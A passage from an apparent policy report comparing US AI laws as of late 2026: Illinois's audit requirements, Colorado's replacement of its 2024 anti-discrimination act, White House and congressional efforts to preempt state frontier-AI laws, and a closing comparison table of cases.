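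The models had also become more alarming after Claude Mythos arrived in April. Secure AI's policy director testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The effect of this alarm is hard to separate from that of the labs' support, which may have been partly a response to the same models. Illinois perhaps also had less to fear than California, where most of the big American developers have their headquarters.

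*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois fits this pattern only in part, because large developers commonly published frameworks but did not commonly submit to yearly public audits. Industry support seems to be a better explanation for the law's passage than light requirements, although the audit's limited consequences surely made the law easier to support.

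### Auditing without agreed standards

The most serious objection to the audits is that there is no agreed way to do them. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but Bos (2026), writing to Pritzker for the trade group NetChoice, argued that none exist for the safety of frontier models, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned in its own veto request of "process for process's sake". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted Illinois to wait and see how the other states' laws worked.

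The NYU Stern Center replies that compulsory audits will create demand for auditors and standards, and that the Illinois audit is modest enough to manage without agreed safety benchmarks. The second point is stronger, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without such benchmarks. Bos's claim that compliance is impossible is therefore exaggerated.

The objection is stronger when deciding whether a promise was kept requires judgement. If a framework commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards, two competent auditors could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the company had substantially complied. Since the developer picks the auditor, it has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. A licensing body could discipline auditors who were too lenient, but Illinois has none. The early draft of SB 53 would have given the profession two more years to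 develop.

CCIA preferred the approach of Virginia, which passed a law in 2026 that requires a state department to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, whether objective measures of risk exist, and whether the state could license the verifiers. This might produce better auditors, but it places no duty on developers in the meantime. CCIA's argument is at least as good a reason to write standards before 2028 as it is to veto the Illinois bill.

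California has considered voluntary outside checks on AI models. The 2025 version of state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify models. Developers that chose to seek certification and obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. It is unclear how much of this arrangement the 2026 version kept, or whether that version became law.

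### Whether disclosure led to audits

Some observers see Illinois's law as a natural next step. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risks to making them show that their processes work. This order is practical because auditors need written promises to check companies against, and the disclosure laws had already made companies publish them. Illinois could also take nearly all its text from two existing laws, so legislators had only one main new provision to debate.

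The history doesn't neatly fit the theory of a steady progression from disclosure to audits. Demands for audits go back at least to SB 1047, before the disclosure laws. Legislators elsewhere removed the audits and kept the disclosure requirements, so Illinois was reviving an old idea. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* had also proposed audits for Illinois earlier in 2026. New York's law is further evidence against the theory, because the state enacted it after California's and didn't add audits.

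Illinois legislators had not learned much from the disclosures themselves either. When the House voted, California's law had applied for less than five months, New York's had not started, and California's first figures on incidents were seven months away. If the earlier laws helped, they probably did so by getting companies used to the basic duties and showing politicians that such a law could pass.

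A common template can also make later changes harder. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the "real question" was whether these laws would lead to stronger ones or lock in modest standards. Lehane now supports audits but warns of "policy creep" if states go beyond the shared elements. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which suggests that the company can still change its position after a serious incident. A better test of the theory would be whether California or New York, which both started with disclosure, adds audits to its law.

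## Colorado: a duty of care replaced by notice and appeal rights

Colorado repealed a heavy AI duty before anyone had enforced it. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems did not discriminate. Legislators postponed it once, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which mostly requires companies to give people notices, explanations and a chance to appeal. Frontier-model legislation has no comparable case, because California's SB 1047 never became law and New York's ban on dangerous releases was in effect for about a week at most.

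The Colorado act applied more to employers, landlords and banks than to AI laboratories, so it is hard to know what its failure implies for laws that cover a handful of developers.

### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had no compute threshold. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A small scoring program running on a laptop could be covered if a landlord used it to choose tenants. General-purpose chatbots, however large, were normally not covered if their usage policies banned discriminatory and harmful content and nobody used them for such decisions.

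The act required developers of these systems and "deployers", the businesses that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

Like SB 1047, the act would have let a court judge a company's care against an outside standard. It was more predictable, though, because a court would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the act's more specific duties. A deployer had to:

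- run a risk management programme, judged against recognized frameworks such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification
- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated
- notify people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal.

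Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. A 30-person letting agency with a tenant-scoring tool would have had to explain its rejections, and if it grew to 50 people, it would also have needed a yearly impact assessment.

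The act probably covered thousands of businesses. By comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected its 2024 reporting rule for frontier developers to affect at most 15 companies.

### From signature to repeal

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business federation, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed it without checking whether existing laws left a gap.

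Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but attached a letter listing his reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he worried about the effect on the state's AI industry and about a "patchwork" of state rules. Longterm Wiki quotes him as objecting to a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he wanted the industry and others to help "fine tune" the act before it took effect. Within a month, state leaders promised to revise the act after local businesses complained that its definition of AI was too broad.

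Legislators took two years to agree on a revision. At a special session in August 2025, they delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024, since updated). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Jenner & Block, 2026) reports that they could agree on little else.

On 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act's new start date, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. According to Jenner & Block, xAI argued that the act compelled speech and favoured certain viewpoints, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

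The federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. Four months earlier, Trump had issued an order against such laws that set up a federal task force to challenge them.

The Justice Department's objection was mainly about equal protection: the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, yet exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act did exempt systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. But it covered only "unlawful" disparities, so Colorado could reply that the act mostly told companies to look for disparities that were already illegal.

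Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A task force convened by Polis had spent the previous six months working out a new framework, as Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes. That work began months before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have added pressure, as the June deadline surely did, but it can't explain why the state wanted a different law.

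A change of personnel can't explain it either. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts and Polis signed both.

### The old and new duties compared

The 2024 act already contained notice and appeal rights. In 2026, legislators removed the act's heavier duties and kept a reduced version of those rights. The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

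| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Required, except for some small deployers | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Must describe the system and its purpose | Must disclose that the company uses such a system; a prominent public posting is enough |
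| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | A description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Correction | People can correct wrong personal data | Same, but the right excludes opinions, predictions and scores |
| Human review | Part of an appeal, if technically feasible | Available "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

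After the change to human review, a bank that rejects 50,000 loan applications a year might argue that having an employee look at every appeal would be commercially unreasonable because of the cost, even if it was technically possible. But the new act is stricter about what counts as a review than the old act, under which a quick glance by a junior employee might have been enough. The reviewer must now have training, the authority to override the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

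The biggest loss is prevention. Suppose a recruitment tool gives older applicants slightly lower scores. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to check for this pattern every year and report any unlawful discrimination it found to the attorney general. Under the new act, each rejected applicant gets an explanation and can correct a wrong employment date, but can't see how the tool treated everyone else.

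Discrimination is still illegal. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, divides fault between them and voids contracts meant to shift the blame. But companies no longer have a duty under this act to look for discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description fits the rights of individuals, but it understates the loss of the duties that applied before anyone was harmed.

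The reports to the attorney general were the closest thing in the old act to a reporting-only duty. Filing one would have cost a company far less than running a risk programme. The duty disappeared anyway, probably because it depended on the concept of algorithmic discrimination, which the new act abandons. Most of the lighter duties that survived give something directly to the person affected, though developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limitations.

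### Rules, litigation and enforcement before January 2027

The new duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by that date. His office filed a first draft on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It is unclear whether the rules are final.

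The act covers only a system that "materially influences" a decision, and much of the argument is about when a system does so. The August draft offered two possible standards, and the October draft adopts the second. The law blog Byte Back (2026) had judged that this one would make it easier for companies to show that they fell outside the act.

It also presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker looked at the system's output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. If a tool recommends rejecting an applicant, and a manager reads the recommendation and rejects the applicant, the employer must show that the manager decided independently. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful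 manager will often agree with an accurate tool. The objection is reasonable, but without some presumption the state would have to prove what the manager was thinking.

Crenshaw also asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties they impose. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and that offer isn't binding. Other business groups also wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

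The statute does not make the act's January start conditional on the rules being ready, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) suggests that it does. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

Enforcement will probably be gentle at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be fixed or was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees.

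The lawsuit's status is harder to establish. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing and enforcement was on hold. The hold presumably applies to the 2024 act, because the new duties can't be enforced before January.

There was still an old act to put on hold because its repeal, like most of SB 26-189, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and nothing in the text postpones the old act's start on 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the duty of care has therefore applied for about five months, though Zweifel-Keegan calls the old act "never implemented".

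The new act should weaken xAI's case once it takes effect. The equal-protection claim depends largely on the duty to prevent discrimination, which the act removes. The company could still argue that the remaining notices compel speech, but against a much milder law.

### Heavy duties or broad coverage

The change can be read as evidence that substantive AI duties are fragile. Legislators removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which Davis Polk counts among the old act's most controversial elements, but kept notices, explanations and appeals. The governor and the main sponsor did not change, and both came to support a lighter law.

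The other reading is that the act failed because it covered so many firms. A duty that is easy for one company can still be a large burden on a state's economy. If 5,000 Colorado businesses each spent 40 hours a year on an impact assessment, the total would be 200,000 hours, forty times what BIS expected its federal reporting rule to require. But if 15 frontier developers had shared the federal work equally, each would have spent about eight times as long as each Colorado business.

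Broad coverage also creates opponents in every legislator's district. Banks, hospitals, insurers and small employers had reasons to complain about the 2024 act, and many would have had to learn AI risk management from scratch, whereas frontier developers already employ people who test models and write safety documents. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules for ordinary companies also suggests that broad duties meet more resistance.

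The new act complicates this reading, because legislators cut the duties much more than the coverage. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. It has new or wider exemptions, especially for health care, but still covers a small employer that screens applicants with AI. If the number of firms had been the only problem, legislators could have kept the duty of care for large companies and exempted everyone else.

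The two explanations are compatible if the problem was the combination of heavy duties and broad coverage. Legislators seem to have accepted light duties for many businesses but not heavy ones. On that view, breadth was the more important cause, because a few large companies could have managed the duties, but applying them to many businesses created a problem for the whole state. The EU provides some support for this view, since it postponed its high-risk rules but kept the duty to mitigate systemic risks for the few developers of the largest models. Colorado's case alone can't show whether breadth mattered more, because the state never tried a heavy duty on a small group.

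For the same reason, Colorado is a poor direct comparison for the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws impose lighter duties than the 2024 act, but they also cover far fewer companies, and either difference could explain why they have lasted. They also address different harms. The Justice Department mainly objected to a duty to prevent disparities between races and sexes, and that objection would have little force against a duty to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

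The 2026 act may be a better test of breadth, because it places fairly light duties on many businesses. Two months before it started, business groups were already asking to delay it.

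## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The main threat to the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois comes from the federal government. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws through Congress, the courts and direct pressure on state legislators. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had overridden any of the three laws.

If Congress overrode SB 53 but required the same reports nationally, the public would still get the same information after the state duty ended. Without a federal requirement, the public would lose that information.

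### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. States could have kept general laws that treated AI like any other technology. But the bill listed documentation among the requirements they could not impose specifically on AI models, so laws that required only a short report would have been unenforceable, as would laws that required a licence.

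Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, which made it easier to fit into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer in the Senate, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

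The vote left states free to pass transparency laws for frontier models, but those laws were not the main reason for it. SB 53 was still a bill, and Governor Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act. Opponents of the federal override talked mostly about much better-known laws, such as those on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. Biden's reporting duty had disappeared in January 2025 because it was part of a large package, but six months later being grouped with more prominent laws helped the light state duties.

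### The executive order and the task force

After Congress declined to act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so this one directed federal agencies to use their existing powers. The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, for instance by arguing that their laws interfered with interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.

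The order criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's, which then still contained a duty of care. But the order's instructions also covered light duties. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information". The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The commission's power to impose such a standard on AI developers is doubtful.

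There is no sign that the federal government has sued over the lighter frontier laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Its only known court action against a state AI law is the Colorado case, which concerns a heavier duty and which it joined on xAI's side in April 2026. This is what one would expect if lighter duties are safer from federal challenge.

The choice has other plausible explanations, though. In Colorado a company had already sued, and the government only had to join. No large developer seems to have challenged SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. The Justice Department's equal-protection complaint about Colorado also doesn't apply to SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. The argument from interstate commerce has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

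The remaining argument is that compulsory reports violate free speech, which applies to light duties as much as heavy ones. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, even though this is close to the lightest duty a state can impose. SB 53 may have avoided lawsuits more because large developers accept it than because its requirements are light.

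### The White House framework of March 2026

The December order also told White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models at all, because it considered development inherently interstate. States would have kept their general consumer protection and child safety laws, and control over their own use of AI.

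The recommendations opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and did not propose a national version of the published safety frameworks or incident reports that SB 53 requires. If Congress had followed them closely, the three state laws would probably have lost most of their force and the public would have got little in return. The recommendations were therefore closer to the 2025 moratorium than to the bills that members of Congress wrote later in the year.

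### Utah's HB 286

A month before it published the framework, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, by name. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced the light transparency bill in a state Republicans controlled. It used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53's main duties.

According to PPC Land (2026), the bill would have required these developers to publish safety plans and protect child users, and would have shielded whistleblowers. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), adds that developers would have had to report serious safety incidents, and that the bill created no new agency and gave individuals no right to sue. The child-protection duties went beyond California's SB 53, but the rest of the bill was about as light as that law.

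On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the Utah Senate. The office said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". Its only stated reason was that the bill goes against the administration's AI agenda. Supporters complained to News From The States that the White House had offered no specific objections. They considered the bill the bare minimum and stressed that it didn't tell companies how to build their systems.

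By calling HB 286 "unfixable," the White House also left Fiefia with nothing to negotiate. It did not ask for a lighter version, whereas legislators in California and New York had made their bills lighter until they could pass.

The bill still reached the floor of the Utah House. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that Fiefia told legislators about a teenager who had died after using a chatbot, and argued that the developer had ignored its own safety protocols to release the chatbot before a competitor's. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside during debate, and it never received a final vote.

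Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". McKay was not neutral, and Snider's reasons are less clear. White House opposition is the most likely main cause of the bill's failure, because the White House intervened directly and in writing during the session. However, Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and bills often run out of time without federal opposition.

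The intervention annoyed other Republicans. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. They cited the December order's exemptions, which included child safety. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its compromise with conservative states. The complaint is fair politically but weaker legally, because the exemptions only limited what the president's advisers could ask Congress to override and did not stop the White House from lobbying against a bill.

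Utah was also an easier target than California because its Republican legislators had reasons to avoid a public fight with a Republican president. A memo from the Trump administration would have achieved little in California, which Democrats run. In April Axios reported that White House officials had contacted lawmakers in several other Republican states to push for changes to AI bills. One legislator objected to "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

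HB 286 never became law, so it provides no evidence of how long a light duty lasts after enactment. It does suggest that even light duties can attract opposition. The White House singled out the bill even though it was a transparency measure with a high compute threshold and covered only a handful of companies, and the White House had no interest in making it lighter.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

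By the summer, members of Congress had started to offer federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

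Senators were working on a separate draft but have published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the draft's terms from a Reuters report based on congressional aides and others close to the talks. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The table includes the details of that bill from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

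| Proposal | Trigger | Information duties | Substantive duties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | 10^26 operations, with revenue above $50 million for basic duties and $500 million for the rest | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, audits twice a year | Follow the company's own framework | No state laws on model development for three years |
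| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Much the same, plus public registration | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; obey emergency orders to suspend a model | No "new" state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Senate draft (September) | The most advanced capabilities; no compute figure reported | Still under negotiation | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; obey orders blocking a release | Overrides state AI laws |
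| Anthropic's draft (October) | Not reported | Outside evaluations, without licensed evaluators | Obey a block if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

None of these proposals would replace the state laws with a reporting-only trigger. The Senate draft's duty of care resembles the central requirement of California's vetoed SB 1047. A national law could therefore override light state duties and impose heavier ones.

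This is partly the result of bargaining. Safety groups had little reason to give up the state laws for an equally light federal one, because they would also lose the chance to strengthen those laws later. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, who runs ARI, objected there that the June draft would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a maximum.

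Some supporters of preemption wanted one national law, whatever duties it contained. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) replied that a federal framework could help consumers and companies only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

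### The June draft

The June draft would have prohibited states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as everything a company does before release, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could have kept their laws on the use of AI, as well as general laws such as those California's attorney general is now using against OpenAI.

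Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Roll Call notes that the text does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. "Federalize" is a fair description for most of the information those laws require. Large developers would still have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the incident reports and sue over violations. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation for each day it continued, whereas California's is $1 million per violation in total.

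The draft would also have covered more incidents, because it counted any loss of control of a frontier model as reportable, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 15 days, which SB 53 did not require.

Some information would have been lost under the draft. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have made AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI challenged, unenforceable. Its list of required disclosures doesn't include training data. Companies with revenue below $50 million would have had no duties, however large their models, while SB 53 requires them to publish basic reports. The draft would have required officials to set up a confidential channel for reports on the risks of using models internally, but it did not clearly require developers to use it.

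Unlike those in Illinois, the auditors would have judged whether a company's framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, as well as whether the company followed it. The government would have licensed the auditors and could have revoked a licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe. The audit reports would have gone to the Commerce Department and been exempt from freedom of information requests, whereas Illinois developers will have to publish their audit reports with redactions.

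If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027, states would have lost their powers that day, but large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish a federal framework, which could have left a gap of a year. The reporting duties, the audits and the ban on state laws would all have expired in January 2030 unless Congress renewed them, so the federal duty to have a framework might have applied for only two years. After that, the state laws would presumably have become enforceable again, because preemption blocks a state law without repealing it.

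### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill fixed several of these problems. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, whatever its revenue. The main duties would start once a company had both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover some heavily funded start-ups that the states' $500 million revenue threshold leaves out. Developers would also have to report the risks of using models internally.

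Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. Those assessments would stay confidential. The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its framework, and a redacted version of the audit report would be public.

The bill also lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold, but not lower it. The official could therefore exempt smaller developers if training runs of 10^26 operations became routine. If a much more efficient method made dangerous models possible at 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

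The heaviest new power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the danger remained. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to give reasons for an action on safety grounds like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, and the company could demand a hearing. The Commerce Department might still be able to use export controls for a different reason.

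### What "new" state duties means

The bill's effect on existing state laws is less clear. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers. The Foundation for American Innovation and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* both take this to mean new state laws. On that reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive, because the three states enacted them before the bill was introduced.

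The same summary, however, describes the clause as aimed at those three laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, also seems to have expected the clause to affect them. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive comments published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, AVERI asks Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements are ready, which would make little sense if the existing laws were safe.

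Even on the narrower reading, states could keep their existing duties but not add new ones, so they could not fix the weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. California probably could not add the monitoring during training that OpenAI asked for in August 2026, and New York's new AI office might not be able to require reports of near misses.

### Who would see the information

Either House text would move most of the states' reporting to Washington and add to it. The changes would affect the public and government officials differently:

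| Information | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Public | Public | Public |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Usually not reportable | Reported to Commerce | Reported to Commerce |
| Checks on whether a company follows its framework | Public in Illinois from 2028, with redactions | Confidential | Public, with redactions |
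| Judgements on whether safeguards are adequate | Not required | Confidential | Confidential |
| Summaries of training data | Public in California | Not required | Probably still public in California |

Officials would learn more under either text than they do now. The public would lose some information under the June draft, but probably not under the July bill.

Moving the duties to Washington would also make enforcement depend more on one government. Under current law, New York's attorney general may act from January 2027 on a violation that California's ignores. Both House texts partly preserve this by letting state attorneys general sue. But both texts would rely on the Commerce Department to write rules and license some of the auditors, and the department abandoned its own reporting rule for AI developers after the 2025 change of government. The July bill would put the duties in a statute,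 but a hostile administration could still enforce them weakly or understaff the new office. The LessWrong post argues that the bill does little to establish that office.

### The prospects in Congress

The July bill won over many critics of the June draft. In the comments Trahan's office collected, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it by far the best AI safety bill anyone has introduced, but expects passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

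The Senate talks involve more powerful people: Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Stan, they disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. They were also still discussing how much power the government should have to stop a release. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

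*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced another House plan, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Its sponsors include Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The plan is still an outline, and its exact trigger, duties and effect on state laws could change, so it can't yet be compared closely with the July bill.

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's will have taken effect two days earlier.

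## Which explanation fits the cases

Light duties on AI developers have been easier to enact than heavy ones, but they have not clearly lasted longer. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Trigger | Heaviest duty | Legal form | Sponsors | Industry position | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Report to the Commerce Department | Executive order | Biden | Some objections, few about cost | Revoked in January 2025 |
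| US licence to export model weights, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Get permission | Federal regulation | Biden administration | Strong opposition, mainly to chip quotas | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| US model reviews, 2026 | Secret cyber benchmark | None on paper | Executive order | Trump | Leading developers cooperate | In operation |
| EU notification duty | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission | EU statute | EU institutions | Some companies wanted a pause | In force, unchanged |
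| EU systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP or designation | Reduce risks | EU statute | EU institutions | Most large developers signed the code, Meta refused | In force, unchanged |
| EU high-risk duties | Sensitive uses | Show compliance before sale | EU statute | EU institutions | Widespread complaints | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care | Bill | Democrats | Mostly opposed | Vetoed in 2024 |
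| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Follow own framework | State statute | Democrats | Anthropic in favour, trade groups against | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Do not release dangerous models | State statute | Democrats | Trade groups against | Rewritten in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | 10^26 operations | Follow own framework | State statute | Democrats | Local trade group welcomed it | Starts in January 2027 |
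| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Follow own framework, with yearly audits | State statute | Both parties | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour, trade groups against | Starts in 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Consequential decisions | Take reasonable care | State statute | Democrats | Business groups against | Delayed, then replaced |
| Utah HB 286 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety plans and protect child users | Bill | Republican | Unclear | Shelved after White House opposition |

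Counting the rows would overstate the evidence for light duties. New York and Illinois copied most of their text from California, so the three state laws are closer to one success than to three. Only California's law has started to apply, and it has been in application for only eleven months. Comparing pairs of similar duties is more informative because some of the possible causes are the same within each pair.

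### Four matched pairs

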